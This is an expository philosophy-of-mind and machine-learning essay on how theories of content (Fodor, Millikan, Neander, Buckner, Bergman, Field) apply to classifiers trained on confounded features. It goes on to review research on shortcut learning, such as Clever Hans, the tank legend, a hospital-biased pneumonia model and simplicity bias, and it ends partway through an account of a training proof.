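Theories that determine a state's content by how probable *X* is given the state have trouble with disjunctions, because "dog or fox" is always at least as probable as "dog". Using the probability of the state given *X* avoids this. Suppose dogs trigger the state, *B*, 90 per cent of the time and distant foxes 30 per cent, and the two are equally common. Then Pr(*B* | dog) is 0.9 and Pr(*B* | dog or fox) is only 0.6, so the state counts as representing "dog".

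But now the retinal pattern wins instead. Call it *C*, and suppose that dogs affect the state only by way of *C*. Then

Pr(*B* | *X*) = Pr(*C* | *X*) × Pr(*B* | *C*) + Pr(not-*C* | *X*) × Pr(*B* | not-*C*).

The right-hand side is a weighted average of Pr(*B* | *C*) and Pr(*B* | not-*C*). Since *C* makes the state more probable, Pr(*B* | *C*) is the larger of the two, and the average can't exceed it. The state is therefore at least as probable given the pattern as given a dog.

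Roche and Sober then combine the theories with "and" and "or", which produces 240 hybrids. Some hybrids handle the disjunction problem and some handle the distality problem, but none handles both. A theory based on the ordinary statistical correlation coefficient also fails. These failures are serious because the tests are lenient. A theory passes if it gives the right answer for even one possible set of probabilities, however unrealistic.

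The calculation about the retina also applies to an image classifier, since objects affect its output only through the pixels. Some description of the pixels will predict a "yes" at least as well as "there is a square" does. Testing on more separating examples would give better estimates of these probabilities, but it could not make "there is a square" a better predictor than every description of the pixels. Any reason to say that the concept is of the object rather than its image therefore has to come from something other than these probabilities.

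### Fodor's theory of asymmetric dependence

Fodor's later theory adds that some causes of a thought depend on others. Margolis (1998), in *How to Acquire a Concept*, explains this with a crumpled bag that looks like a cat at night. Both cats and such bags reliably make a person think "cat", but the bags do so only because cats do. If cats stopped prompting the thought, the bags would stop too, whereas people could learn to recognise the bags and still think "cat" when they saw a cat.

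In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, a state represents *X*s if three conditions hold:

1. It is a law that *X*s cause the state.
2. If anything else causes the state, it does so only because *X*s do, and *X*s do not cause the state only because the other thing does.
3. This dependence holds at a single time, so that breaking the link with *X*s would break the other links at once.

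The theory treats error as one case of a concept being triggered by something it is not about. Thinking about fur, for example, may regularly lead someone to think of cats. This is not a mistake, and it is no reason to say that CAT means "cat or thought about fur".

For a square detector that responds to colour, the theory gives the same result as the basic test. The detector outputs "yes" for red squares only because they are red. It would not do so if they were blue, and it also outputs "yes" for red circles. The theory therefore implies that the network's state represents red things.

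Lookalikes are a bigger problem for the theory when the learner can't tell them apart. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives an argument by Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa about jadeite and nephrite, the two kinds of jade, before anyone could distinguish them. If jadeite stopped triggering the concept, nephrite would stop too, and vice versa. This dependence is symmetric, so the concept can't be of either mineral alone. It can't be of jade in general either, because the link with jade would fail if either mineral stopped triggering the concept. Taken strictly, the theory therefore gives the concept no content.

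Putnam finds the same symmetry in the word "soldier" in his lecture *A Theory of Reference*. People who pretend to be soldiers cause others to say "soldier", as real soldiers do. For pretenders to stop having this effect, the word would most likely have to mean something else, and then real soldiers would stop causing people to say it too. Fodor could imagine people who are never fooled by pretenders, but Putnam thinks such people are too unlike us to settle what our word means.

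An experiment on the network would not by itself settle whether its "yes" to bags depends on its "yes" to cats. A researcher could change the weights until cats no longer produced a "yes", and then check whether bags still did. But many changes would have that effect on cats, and some would leave the answer to bags as it was. A single verdict would require a reason to treat one of these changes as the right one, and Fodor's three conditions don't provide it.

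### How a learner can allow for fakes

Fodor's conditions also don't explain how a learner comes to meet them. Margolis proposes an answer for concepts of natural kinds, such as cats and bees. A person may meet the conditions by having a scientific theory of the kind, or by relying on experts, as Putnam does with elms. Margolis is most interested in a child who has no theory and relies on no experts but has seen some bees.

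The child notices how bees look, move and sound, and Margolis calls this collection of signs the *syndrome* of the kind. The child also believes that something hidden makes a thing a bee and causes these signs. A good fake will fool the child at first. But if the child found out that the fake lacked whatever produces the signs in real bees, the child would stop calling it a bee and would still call real bees by that name. This is the asymmetry that Fodor's theory needs, and it doesn't require the child to know what the hidden property is.

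Margolis cites research suggesting that children have this tendency to look past appearances by the age of three or four, and perhaps by two. In simple tasks they will ignore a strong resemblance between two things, and they seem to understand that an object's insides can matter more to what it is than its outsides. He acknowledges that these results could be interpreted differently, and he says we don't yet know how children decide which objects to treat this way.

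Margolis's account improves on Dretske's test by considering how a learner responds to further evidence about the same object, as well as its first answer. An ordinary image classifier may have learned the syndrome of bees, meaning their typical visible properties, but it lacks the other half of what Margolis describes because it gives one answer per picture and can't withdraw it after learning what is inside the object. The account also requires a hidden property that causes the visible ones, so it doesn't cover a concept like "square".

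### The learner who met only robot cats

Baker's *On a causal theory of content* (1989) presents a hard case for Fodor's theory. A learner forms a concept she calls "cat" entirely from robot cats that look like real ones. Later she sees a real cat and thinks "cat". There are three possible interpretations of her concept.

One verdict is that her concept is of robot cats, so she is wrong about the real cat. This follows naturally if samples fix the kind, and Prinz's condition about the first cause of a concept supports it. Fodor can't appeal to the order of events, because his third condition concerns dependence at a single time. That condition is useful in cases like the Stanford Encyclopedia's example of someone who comes to apply a concept to dogs purely by observing foxes. It would be odd to conclude that this person's concept means "fox".

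If she had learned the word from people who knew real cats, her concept might instead be of cats, and she would have been wrong about every robot she met. But if she formed the concept on her own, nothing in her responses suggests that it is of cats rather than robots.

The remaining verdict is that her concept covers both kinds and she has made no mistake. Her responses support this verdict best, since she would accept either kind and neither link depends asymmetrically on the other. As with jade, Fodor's conditions may not strictly allow this, but Margolis takes a lack of asymmetry as evidence that a concept covers both kinds.

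Margolis mentions two of Fodor's replies to Twin Earth cases, which raise the same difficulty. One adds a clause about the actual world, which may exclude XYZ because XYZ doesn't exist. This doesn't help with Baker's story, because it contains both robot cats and real ones. The other reply is that such cases are rare. That may be a fair defence of a theory about human thought, but in confounded training data the target and a lookalike often occur together.

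Fodor does better to accept that the learner's concept covers both the target and its lookalike. The disjunction problem counts against a theory that makes error impossible for every state, and Roche and Sober allow that a theory may imply that a few states are never false. The drawback is that a learner who can't tell a target from its lookalike never has a concept of the target alone, even if all her samples were of the target.

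Margolis's treatment of a scientist who discovers XYZ suggests a way to decide between the verdicts. Suppose the learner finds out that most of her "cats" contain motors and that the new one doesn't. If she stops calling the living animal a cat, that is evidence that her concept was of the robots. If she keeps calling both cats even when she can tell them apart, her concept probably covered both. A classifier with fixed weights would keep labeling both as cats whatever anyone discovered about their insides, so by this standard it has the wider concept.

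## Function, later correction, and the view that nothing settles the answer

A theory that defines what a state represents only by what triggers it has trouble explaining how the state can be wrong. *Teleosemantics* is a family of theories, developed from the 1980s onwards, that also take the state's function into account. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but its function is to pump, because natural selection preserved hearts for pumping. A diseased heart that can't pump still has that function. On these theories, a state represents what it has the function of indicating, or what it has the function of helping its user deal with, so it can be wrong by failing at that function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* reports that some proponents count learning, as well as evolution, as a kind of selection.

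### The frog and the speck

Dretske adopted a theory of this kind in 1986, but saw a difficulty with it. Some ocean bacteria that need to avoid oxygen contain tiny magnets, which pull them down towards oxygen-free sediment. A bar magnet held nearby can draw them up into oxygen-rich water, where they die. This is an error if the magnets' function is to indicate oxygen-free sediment, but not if their function is to indicate magnetic north. Dretske admitted that both descriptions are plausible.

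Most of the debate since then has been about a frog that snaps at anything small, dark and moving. Such things are usually insects, but the frog will also snap at an airgun pellet. Karen Neander holds that the frog's visual state represents what the visual system was selected to respond to, which is something small, dark and moving. A frog's eyes and brain don't react to nutritional value, and evolution can't have favoured a sensitivity that no frog had. On her view, the state is therefore correct when a pellet triggers it, and in error when the system malfunctions, as when a brain-damaged frog tries to catch an experimenter's hand.

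Millikan looks instead at the systems that use the state, such as the frog's digestion, and asks what had to be true when using the state helped those systems survive and spread in the past. Snapping fed the frog only when there was food where it snapped. On her view, the state therefore represents frog food, and when a pellet triggers it, the state misrepresents the pellet as food.

Paul Pietroski invented a case against Millikan that closely resembles a confounded training set. The kimu are colour-blind creatures until a mutation gives some of them a brain state triggered by red. They enjoy this state, so they climb the nearest hill every morning to see the sunrise. The climb keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads for that reason alone. On Millikan's theory, the state means roughly "fewer snorf this way". Yet a kimu may never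 have seen a snorf, and would walk into a group of them if someone planted a red flag there.

The flag among the snorf is a separating example, and the kimu go by colour. Neander's theory implies, as Pietroski holds, that the state represents red. Millikan accepts the odd result because she thinks a state can represent a property that doesn't cause it. Otherwise, she argues, a tortoise could never represent something as food, since nobody can see that a thing is nutritious. Her argument is fair for food but less convincing for the kimu, because a liking for red explains their behaviour well.

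### Functions that come from training

A neural network has no ancestors, but training does something similar to selection. The philosopher Rosa Cao points out that in machine learning an *objective function*, the score that training tries to improve, takes the place of evolutionary fitness. Nicholas Shea's theory explicitly includes functions acquired this way. Frances Egan quotes his definition of a *task function*, which has two conditions:

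1. The system produces the outcome robustly, which for Shea means in response to a range of inputs and in a range of circumstances.
2. Evolution, learning or the outcome's contribution to an organism's survival has stabilised its production, or somebody designed the system to produce it.

Shea's first condition excludes a network that answers at random. Such a network doesn't robustly sort squares from circles, so sorting them isn't its task function, whatever its trainer wanted. The condition also counts against a square detector that relies on colour, because it sorts squares from circles only while every square is red.

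If training strengthened a unit in the square detector that responds to red, Neander's reasoning implies that the unit represents red, the lookalike. Training can only have strengthened a response the unit already had, and the unit did not respond to shape. Neander adds that a system responds to objects by means of responding to light, and not the other way round, so the unit would represent red objects rather than reddish pixels. Bergman (2021), in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, notes that many philosophers think this addition fails.

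Millikan's reasoning favours the target. The later layers of the network use the unit's activity to produce an answer. The trainer labelled by shape, so the answer "yes" matched the label only when the picture showed a square. Responding to red helped only because the red things were squares, just as snapping at specks helped frogs only because the specks were food.

However, this result depends on the labeller. If the sorter who labels jadeite by eye would have given nephrite the same label, then a "yes" from the network matched the label only if the stone looked like jadeite to the sorter. Millikan's theory then favours the lookalike too. It may even favour the lookalike for the square detector, since one could say that a match required only that someone had marked the picture "yes". Critics raise a similar worry about the frog. A meal helped the frog's ancestors only if the fly carried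 no disease and no crow stood nearby, so perhaps the frog's state represents uninfected food with no crow nearby.

Mallory's *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings* applies Millikan's approach to a real algorithm. A word embedding is a list of numbers that stands for a word inside a program. Word2Vec, an influential method from 2013, adjusts these numbers until they predict well which words appear near each other, and words with similar meanings end up with similar lists. On Mallory's analysis, the embeddings describe the contexts in which words appear, so the list for "Paris" describes the contexts of that word rather than the city. Because the algorithm only needed to predict nearby words, this case shows that a theory based on what users need doesn't always favour the more ambitious content.

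Researchers who study the insides of networks use two methods that roughly match this division. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) describes them as finding what activates a unit, and changing the unit's activity to see how the output changes. If amplifying a unit makes a system talk about cats, that is some evidence that the unit represents cats. In the square detector, amplifying the red unit would produce more "yes" answers. But this wouldn't show whether "yes" means "red" or "square", and neither method reveals why training strengthened the unit.

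### Properties that always occurred together

Fodor objects that selection can't favor responding to one property over responding to another if the two always occur together. If every small, dark, moving speck in the frog's pond is a fly, then snapping at flies and snapping at specks are equally useful. We can describe the function of the frog's snapping either way, and nothing in the frog's history makes one description right.

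The standard reply is that a property is selected *for* only if it helped cause the selection. Hearts always thump when they pump, but only the pumping helped animals survive, so selection was for pumping. The same reasoning rules out some lookalikes in a training set. Suppose the red squares were also larger than the blue circles, but size affected neither the network's answers nor the labels. Then training did not select for detecting size.

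The reply doesn't rule out either red or square, because redness caused the network's answer and squareness caused the label that the answer had to match. Neander raised the same problem for evolution. A gene might alter an antelope's haemoglobin, which improves its oxygen uptake, so that it can graze on higher ground and get a better diet. Selection would favour the gene for all of these effects. A theory needs a further principle to choose one of them as the function that fixes content, and Neander and Millikan differ on what that principle should be.

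Training can also strengthen responses to both features. Take a very simple detector that receives a colour value *r* (+1 for red, −1 for blue) and a shape value *s* (+1 for square, −1 for circle). It answers "yes" with probability *p* = σ(*ar* + *bs*), where σ turns any number into a probability and the weights *a* and *b* start at zero. The usual training method changes the weights after each example by

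Δ*a* = η(*y* − *p*)*r* and Δ*b* = η(*y* − *p*)*s*,

where *y* is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", and η is a small step size. In the confounded set *r* always equals *s*, so both weights receive the same change every time and stay equal. The detector becomes confident about red squares and blue circles. For a red circle, *ar* + *bs* is *a* − *b* = 0, so it answers "yes" with probability 0.5. Training has selected for both features equally. Real networks seldom find two features equally easy to use.

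Another objection is that these theories make content depend on history. Donald Davidson imagined Swampman, an exact physical copy of himself that forms by chance. Swampman has no history of selection, so on these theories his thoughts are about nothing, although his friends would notice no difference. A network with randomly generated weights would also have no content, even if its weights exactly matched those of a trained network. Defenders reply that intuition is a poor guide here. XYZ looks just like water but isn't water, so a state could look just like a thought about water without being one.

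### Where correction would lead

Buckner (2022), in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, tries to ground content in how a learner would correct itself, rather than in the learner's past as the theories above do. He argues that Dretske can't require a perfect correlation during learning, because real learners make mistakes. But if a weaker correlation is enough, a bird's internal state may correlate to some degree with houseflies, flies, prey and dark specks, and the theory doesn't determine which of these the state represents.

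Buckner's learners predict what they will perceive next and revise their concepts when the prediction fails. In one example, a learner takes a plastic decoy for a duck and expects it to quack. When it doesn't, the learner may give quacking more weight in future. Nobody has to tell the learner that the decoy wasn't a duck. Over many revisions, a concept tends to settle on a group of features that reliably occur together in the learner's surroundings, often because they belong to a natural kind.

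Suppose a state now indicates a set of features *F* in an environment *E*. Its content is the property *F*+ that it would most likely come to indicate better in *E* if properly working error-correction revised it. The learner can have this content long before error-correction ends, and even if it never ends.

When Buckner's three-year-old daughter saw a tiger, she called it a big kitty. She had never been better at telling cats from tigers, so earlier perfect use can't be what makes this a mistake. On his theory, it is a mistake because children like her reliably learn to stop calling tigers kitties. The frog will keep snapping at pellets however many it swallows, so it has no content of this forward-looking kind, though it may have a simpler kind.

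A network with fixed weights is like the frog. Buckner refuses to credit an agent with contents beyond the best discriminations it could ever learn to make. This rules out appealing to how the network would change if training resumed, even though the definition says "if it is revised at all". A frozen detector that goes by colour therefore doesn't represent squares. At most it has a simpler content tied to what it responds to now, which favours the lookalike. A language model with fixed weights is a less clear case, because it can still use a correction from earlier in the same conversation.

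For a network that is still learning, the answer depends on its surroundings. Suppose a robot uses the square detector to predict what objects will do when pushed. It takes a red circle for a square and expects it to slide, but the circle rolls. If such errors would lead it to rely on shape, its state already represented squares before it met the first red circle. In a world where red things are hot and shape makes no difference, the same state would represent red things. If the robot only ever meets red squares and blue circles, confusing color with shape will never make its predictions fail. Buckner cites William James, who doubted that we would distinguish cold from wet if every cold thing were wet and every wet thing cold.

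It is strange that two robots with the same weights and the same past could have different concepts because of what each is likely to meet next. The theory also doesn't apply to most image classifiers, even during training. Buckner sets aside networks that learn from labels, because whoever supplies the labels has already decided what counts as an error. That seems right, since a trainer could correct the same square detector towards shape with one set of labels and towards colour with another. He is more interested in networks that learn by predicting their own inputs, which is closer to how language models first learn from text.

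The theory does suggest a useful kind of experiment. Ravens guard their hidden food more carefully when a rival is watching, but sceptics say they may respond only to the direction of the rival's gaze. Bugnyar, Reber and Buckner (2016) first let ravens watch through a peephole as food was hidden. The ravens then hid food beside an open peephole while a loudspeaker played the sounds of another raven. They behaved as if a rival could see them, although there was no gaze to follow. Some sceptics remain unconvinced, but the design separates a target ("can see me") from its usual sign by removing the sign and giving the learner another way to detect the target.

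### Several contents at once

Perhaps the frog's state has no single content. Bergman argues that philosophers disagree about which answer a good theory should give, as well as about which theory gives it. Some want content to explain why the frog's behaviour makes sense, which favours food, while others want it to match what the frog can discriminate, which favours specks. He thinks the best explanation of this disagreement is that the state has both contents, a view he calls *indeterminacy realism*.

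On this view, each content is a separate standard of correctness. When a pellet triggers the frog's state, the state is wrong about food but correct about specks. The state is also a more reliable sign of a speck than of food, but the frog gains more when there is food. For the square detector, "yes" to a red circle is correct by colour and wrong by shape. A researcher who scores the network once by each feature has described the situation fully, and asking which score measures its real errors adds nothing, although the trainer still has to decide which errors matter.

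The view would be empty if it allowed any content at all. Just as many arbitrary labellings fit any training set, countless strange contents fit the frog's past, such as "an insect before next Tuesday or a pellet after it". In a later paper, *Living with semantic indeterminacy*, Bergman (2024) admits that his version of teleosemantics may allow such contents. To exclude them, he relies on a distinction between natural and unnatural resemblances, which he doesn't try to explain. This distinction is much like a learner's preference for simple rules, which also fails to rule out either "red" or "square".

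Bergman first defended the view by comparing it to vagueness. "Tall" has no exact boundary, yet people use it successfully. He later dropped this comparison because he came to think that vagueness is probably a different phenomenon. A state with several contents has a definite list of them, whereas "tall" has no definite list of heights it could mean. The argument from disagreement remains, but it is weaker than it looks. Philosophers might disagree because the question is hard. Researchers who study animals also usually attribute one content to a state, which is odd if there are several. Bergman suggests that these researchers name whichever content suits their current purpose.

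He doesn't think all thoughts are indeterminate. A frog might learn to ignore specks that follow the pop of an airgun. If its state had represented specks all along, the frog would now be failing to register some of them, and we would have to say it had learned badly. It is more natural to say the state represented food and the frog got better at finding it. The more ways to reach a state and use it, the fewer contents fit it. A classifier that turns a picture straight into "yes" or "no" is close to the ordinary frog.

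### Concepts formed from two things

A red square is both red and square, but no stone is both jadeite and nephrite, so a set of stones labelled "jadeite" by eye contains some of each. Neander and Millikan disagree about the red circle, but they would probably agree that answering "yes" to nephrite is not an error. The network learned to respond to a look that the two minerals share, and "yes" matched the sorter's label for both. Buckner allows that, if the network is still learning, correction might split its one concept into two. In that case, the original concept was no more a concept of jadeite than of nephrite.

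Hartry Field developed another answer in *Theory Change and the Indeterminacy of Reference* (1973). Newton's word "mass" corresponds to two quantities in Einstein's physics. *Relativistic mass* grows with speed, and multiplying it by velocity gives a body's momentum. *Rest mass* is the same for every observer. Newton believed that mass was the same for every observer and also gave momentum when multiplied by velocity, and nothing in his use of the word favours one quantity over the other. Field says that the word *partially denoted* each. A sentence containing it is true if it is true on both readings, false if it is false on both, and otherwise neither.

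Field's rule works better for the square detector than for the stones:

| Input that gets "yes" | True on one reading? | True on the other? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red square | yes (red) | yes (square) | true |
| Red circle | yes (red) | no (square) | neither |
| Blue circle | no (red) | no (square) | false |
| Jadeite | yes (jadeite) | no (nephrite) | neither |
| Nephrite | no (jadeite) | yes (nephrite) | neither |
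| Quartz | no (jadeite) | no (nephrite) | false |

The detector's outputs are correct for all its training examples, and only the separating examples are unsettled. A "yes" from the stone-sorting network, however, is never correct, because no stone is both jadeite and nephrite. Adding "jadeite or nephrite" as a third reading would not help, because jadeite would still fail the nephrite reading. Making it the only reading would avoid the problem, but the concept would then cover both minerals.

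In *Confusion* (2002), Joseph Camp describes Fred, who keeps an ant colony and believes it has one big ant, which he calls Charlie. It actually has two. Camp argues that we shouldn't call Fred's thoughts about Charlie true or false, but that we can still judge whether he reasons well. If Fred thinks that Charlie is eating and that Charlie is in the left tunnel, he can validly conclude that an ant in the left tunnel is eating. That conclusion can be false if he watched a different ant each time, but the error comes from his confusion rather than his logic.

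Camp's diagnosis suits a learner that uses a concept to store information. Jadeite has a density of about 3.3 grams per cubic centimetre and nephrite about 3.0. A network that learned one average density from equal numbers of each would predict roughly 3.15, which is wrong for either stone, even if every later calculation was sound. Neither mineral is dominant in that case. If only one stone in a hundred was nephrite, the average would be very close to the density of jadeite, and it would be reasonable to say, with Evans, that jadeite is the dominant source of the concept and that answering "yes" to nephrite is an error.

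The history of jade suggests that later correction can't always settle what an earlier concept covered. Chinese carvers had worked nephrite for thousands of years before jadeite from Burma became common there in the eighteenth century. In 1863 the French mineralogist Alexis Damour showed that the two were different minerals, but people went on calling both jade. They could instead have kept the word for nephrite and called jadeite a lookalike, as they had done with gold and pyrite. The chemical difference didn't settle which choice to make. A trainer who discovers nephrite among the jadeite can likewise either relabel the stones or decide that the network was meant to detect jade.

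## The case that networks learn the easier of two matching features

In the early 1900s a horse called Hans drew crowds across Germany by appearing to do arithmetic. His owner, the mathematics teacher Wilhelm von Osten, asked questions, and Hans tapped out the answers with a hoof. A commission of thirteen people, including a circus manager and the director of the Berlin zoo, found no trickery. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then tested Hans with the questioner hidden from view. Hans got 50 of 56 answers right when he could see the questioner and 2 of 35 when he couldn't. He also failed when he could see a questioner who didn't know the answer.

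Pfungst found that questioners tensed up as the taps approached the right number and relaxed when Hans reached it. Hans stopped tapping when they relaxed, and von Osten didn't know he was giving a signal. In the lessons, "tap the right number" and "tap until the person relaxes" had always produced the same answer, and for a horse, watching a person is much easier than arithmetic.

Many researchers think that when two features match the labels equally well, a neural network tends to learn to rely on whichever is easier to extract from the input.

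### Tanks, X-rays and a patch in the corner

The most popular example of a network taking a shortcut probably never happened. In the usual telling, the US Army has a neural network trained to find camouflaged tanks in photographs. The network does perfectly on held-back photographs but fails the Army's own tests, because the original photographs showed tanks on cloudy days and empty forest on sunny ones. The essay *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* traces versions of the story back to 1992 and finds no record of the experiment. The versions differ on what the network relied on (the weather, the time of day or how the film was developed) and on its task (finding hidden tanks, telling American tanks from Russian ones or telling real tanks from plywood copies). *Detecting Tanks*, a blog post, adds that even the earliest sources call the story a "legend" or "possibly apocryphal", and that nobody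 who worked on such a project has come forward.

The story may have started with a comment from an audience member. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled attending a talk in Los Angeles, roughly half a century earlier, about a network that detected tanks, where he stood up and suggested that it had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. The essay concludes that the researchers had built their training set in a way that avoided this problem. It also corrects a similar story about a network that told wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. That network existed, but its makers deliberately trained it badly to see whether people could spot the fault.

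In 2018 John Zech and colleagues reported a pneumonia classifier that had learned to recognise hospitals. About 34 per cent of the scans from one hospital system showed pneumonia, against about 1 per cent from another, and a network could identify the hospital system correctly for more than 99.9 per cent of scans. Given one scan with pneumonia and one without, a program using only the hospital system would rank them correctly 86 per cent of the time, counting ties as half. The classifier, trained on scans from both systems, scored 93 per cent on this measure with new scans from the same hospitals, but about 82 per cent with scans from a third system.

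Medical researchers still treat this as a problem. *Weight Space Correlation Analysis* (2025) lists scanner model and scan settings as typical shortcuts, and reports that classifiers can predict a patient's self-reported race from a chest X-ray with high accuracy. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) warns that relying on such attributes can make decisions unfair. But the fact that one network can predict race from a scan doesn't show that another uses race to diagnose disease.

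Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, trained small networks to tell the handwritten digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9. To create a shortcut, they put a patch of 3 × 3 pixels in the corner of 95 per cent of the images of low digits and 5 per cent of the images of high ones. The parts of a network's output that training fits fastest depended mainly on the patch, which covers 9 of the 784 pixels in a standard handwritten-digit image.

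These cases show that networks use shortcuts, but they provide less evidence about why. The patch was easy to detect, but the researchers didn't compare it with a harder feature that matched the labels equally well. Testing whether ease is the reason requires features that match the labels equally well but differ in difficulty.

### Colour, shape and faces

Scimeca and colleagues ran such a test in 2021 with the fully confounded grid described earlier. They named their design after the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which psychologists use to see how flexibly people switch from one sorting rule to another. If the images vary in *K* features with *L* possible values each, the researchers show the trained network every combination and calculate its accuracy for each feature *k*:

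acc_*k* = (1/*L*^*K*) × Σ Pr[the network's answer = *i*_*k*]

The sum runs over all *L*^*K* combinations, and *i*_*k* is the value of feature *k* in the combination shown. For example, suppose training paired small objects with label 1, triangles with label 2 and blue objects with label 3. If the network then gives a small blue triangle label 3, the answer counts towards its accuracy for colour but not for size or shape.

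The first set of images showed simple shapes on a black background. Colour, size, shape and orientation each had three possible values. The researchers trained a plain feedforward network, a convolutional network called ResNet20 and a vision transformer, ten times each from different starting weights. All three networks scored close to 100 per cent for colour. The feedforward network and the transformer scored about 33 per cent for every other feature, as a network that uses only colour must. ResNet20 also learned some size, shape and orientation, in that order.

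The second set came from a collection of more than 33,000 photographs of faces labelled by age, gender and ethnicity. All three networks relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age. The researchers connect this with the result for colour, since skin colour is a cue to ethnicity. But no feature dominated as colour had with the shapes. The networks probably also relied on something nobody had labelled, because the three features together couldn't account for their perfect accuracy on the combinations used in training.

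Scimeca and colleagues explain these rankings by *descriptive complexity*, also called Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces a given result. A feature is then as complex as the simplest model that can reproduce its labels. Nobody can compute this exactly, so they estimated it by counting the weights in the smallest version of ResNet20 that got fewer than 1 per cent of the training labels wrong.

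| Feature | Weights needed to fit its labels |
|---|---|
| Colour | about 1,200 |
| Size | about 4,600 |
| Shape | about 17,600 |
| Orientation | more than 273,000 |

This is the same order in which ResNet20 relied on the features. To explain why complexity would matter, the researchers cite earlier work on networks with randomly chosen weights. The probability that such a network computes a function *f* is at most about 2^(−*aK*(*f*) + *b*), where *K*(*f*) is the complexity of *f* (not the number of features) and *a* and *b* are constants. Complex functions are therefore rare among the possible settings of the weights. If most of the settings that fit the training set make the network classify by colour, training is likely to end at one of them.

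They tested this idea by first training each network to rely on one feature, using the full grid labelled by that feature. They then disturbed the weights by varying amounts and retrained the networks on the confounded images. Networks that had relied on colour returned to it even after large disturbances, while those that had relied on another feature gradually drifted towards colour. However, networks that had relied on shape withstood larger disturbances than those that had relied on size, even though size was simpler and ResNet20 relied on it more.

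The evidence for a consistent order is strong within this experiment, but the explanation is less certain. The formula applies to weights chosen at random, whereas training follows a particular path through the possible weights. The formula also gives only an upper limit, so it implies that complex rules are rare but not that every simple rule is common.

### Predictivity and availability

In most real data, one feature is easier to use and another matches the labels better. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, set out to measure how networks trade one against the other. A feature's *predictivity* is how reliably it indicates the label. If the feature has a value *z* that is positive or negative, and the label *y* is +1 or −1, its predictivity is

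ρ = Pr(*y* = sign(*z*)).

*Availability* is how easily a network can extract and use a feature. More exactly, it is whatever makes the network use a feature more than its statistical value justifies.

The researchers generated data from two numbers, *z*_c for the intended ("core") feature and *z*_s for the shortcut. They turned these into an input *x* of 100 numbers:

*x* = α_s *z*_s *w*_s + α_c *z*_c *w*_c

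Here *w*_s and *w*_c are fixed random directions, and each α amplifies one feature. Increasing α_s makes the shortcut a larger part of the input without changing how well it predicts the label. The researchers also varied availability by *nesting*, passing a feature through several random nonlinear layers that the network then had to undo to recover it.

Some reliance on a shortcut can be reasonable, because a less reliable feature can still add information. The researchers therefore compared each network with the statistically best classifier for the same data. They measured reliance as how closely a classifier's answers followed the shortcut minus how closely those answers followed the core feature. The *shortcut bias* is the network's reliance minus that of the best classifier.

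The core feature's predictivity was always 0.9. When the shortcut's predictivity was also 0.9, networks relied more on whichever feature was amplified more. When the shortcut was amplified enough, they relied more on it even if it was less predictive than the core feature. This bias was greater in deeper networks, and greater in nonlinear networks than in linear ones, which can only add up weighted inputs.

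The same thing happened with pictures of a circle and a square whose colours predicted the label. A convolutional network relied more on the circle as the circle grew. When the circle was four times as large as the square, the network relied on it too much, even when it was the less predictive of the two. This suggests that networks often use backgrounds partly because a background usually covers more of the picture than the object does.

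Hermann and colleagues tested this with Waterbirds, a widely used image set made by pasting photographs of waterbirds and land birds onto backgrounds of water or land. They trained networks to classify the bird, keeping the bird's predictivity at 0.99 and varying the background's. They then tested the networks on matching pictures, such as a waterbird on water, and on conflicting ones, such as a waterbird on land. As the background became more predictive in training, accuracy rose sharply on matching pictures and fell sharply on conflicting ones. The best possible classifier would have been much less sensitive to the background. They found the same pattern with photographs of celebrities, where networks trained to predict the label "attractive" were influenced by whether the person was smiling.

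These results alone don't establish that the background is easier to use, but the researchers also tried enlarging the bird, removing patches of the background and turning the background grey. Each change raised accuracy on the conflicting pictures, although the background predicted the label as well as before. The effect also appeared when they trained only the final layer on the birds, using a network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. These experiments give better evidence for the role of availability than the ranking of colour and shape does, because the researchers changed how easy a feature was to use and observed the network's reliance change with it.

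### How training favours the easier feature

Researchers often use *simplicity bias*, the tendency of training to find simple functions that fit the data, to explain why networks with millions of weights do well on new examples. The same tendency leads a network to learn a shortcut when the shortcut is simpler than the target. According to Paren's *Sometimes less is more* (2026), Harshay Shah and colleagues found in 2020 that the bias can be so extreme that a network relies on the simplest feature alone, even if other features predict the label better.

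A small change to the simple detector from the previous section shows how this can happen. That detector received a colour value and a shape value, each +1 or −1, and learned to weight them equally. Suppose only the colour values change, to +3 and −3. Each training step changes a weight in proportion to the size of its input, so the colour weight *a* is always three times the shape weight *b*. The colour input is also three times as large as the shape input, so the detector's total is 3*a* + *b* = 10*b* for a red square and 3*a* − *b* = 8*b* for a red circle. Since *b* is positive, the detector outputs "yes" for red circles almost as confidently as for red squares.

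This detector is linear, yet Hermann and colleagues found little shortcut bias in linear networks. Their data, unlike this detector's, included examples on which the two features disagreed. Such examples make one set of weights the best, and a linear network can approach those weights however large the inputs are. Fully confounded data have no such examples, so the size of the inputs can determine which feature the network learns.

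Real networks are nonlinear, and their features are harder to compare. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) prove a result for a rule called *exclusive or*, or XOR. Each input is a list of *d* numbers, each +1 or −1, and the correct answer is "yes" if the first two numbers differ and "no" if they are the same. Neither of these numbers helps predict the answer without the other. The third number is the shortcut, which agrees with the correct answer except in a fraction λ of the examples. The rest are random noise.

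The network has two layers and *p* units. Its output is

*f*(*x*) = (1/*p*) Σ *a*_*j* max(0, *w*_*j* · *x*),

where unit *j* has a list of input weights *w*_*j* and a single output weight *a*_*j*. All the weights start very small. LaBonte and Muthukumar divide training into three stages:

1. In a brief opening stage, each unit's weight on the shortcut comes to have the same sign as its output weight. Every unit then pushes the network's answer towards the one the shortcut suggests.
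2. The shortcut weights grow exponentially, because each step adds an amount roughly proportional to their current size. The weights for XOR can grow at a similar rate, but the term that gets them started is smaller by a factor of about √*d*. With 10,000 input numbers, that is a factor of about 100, ignoring logarithms.
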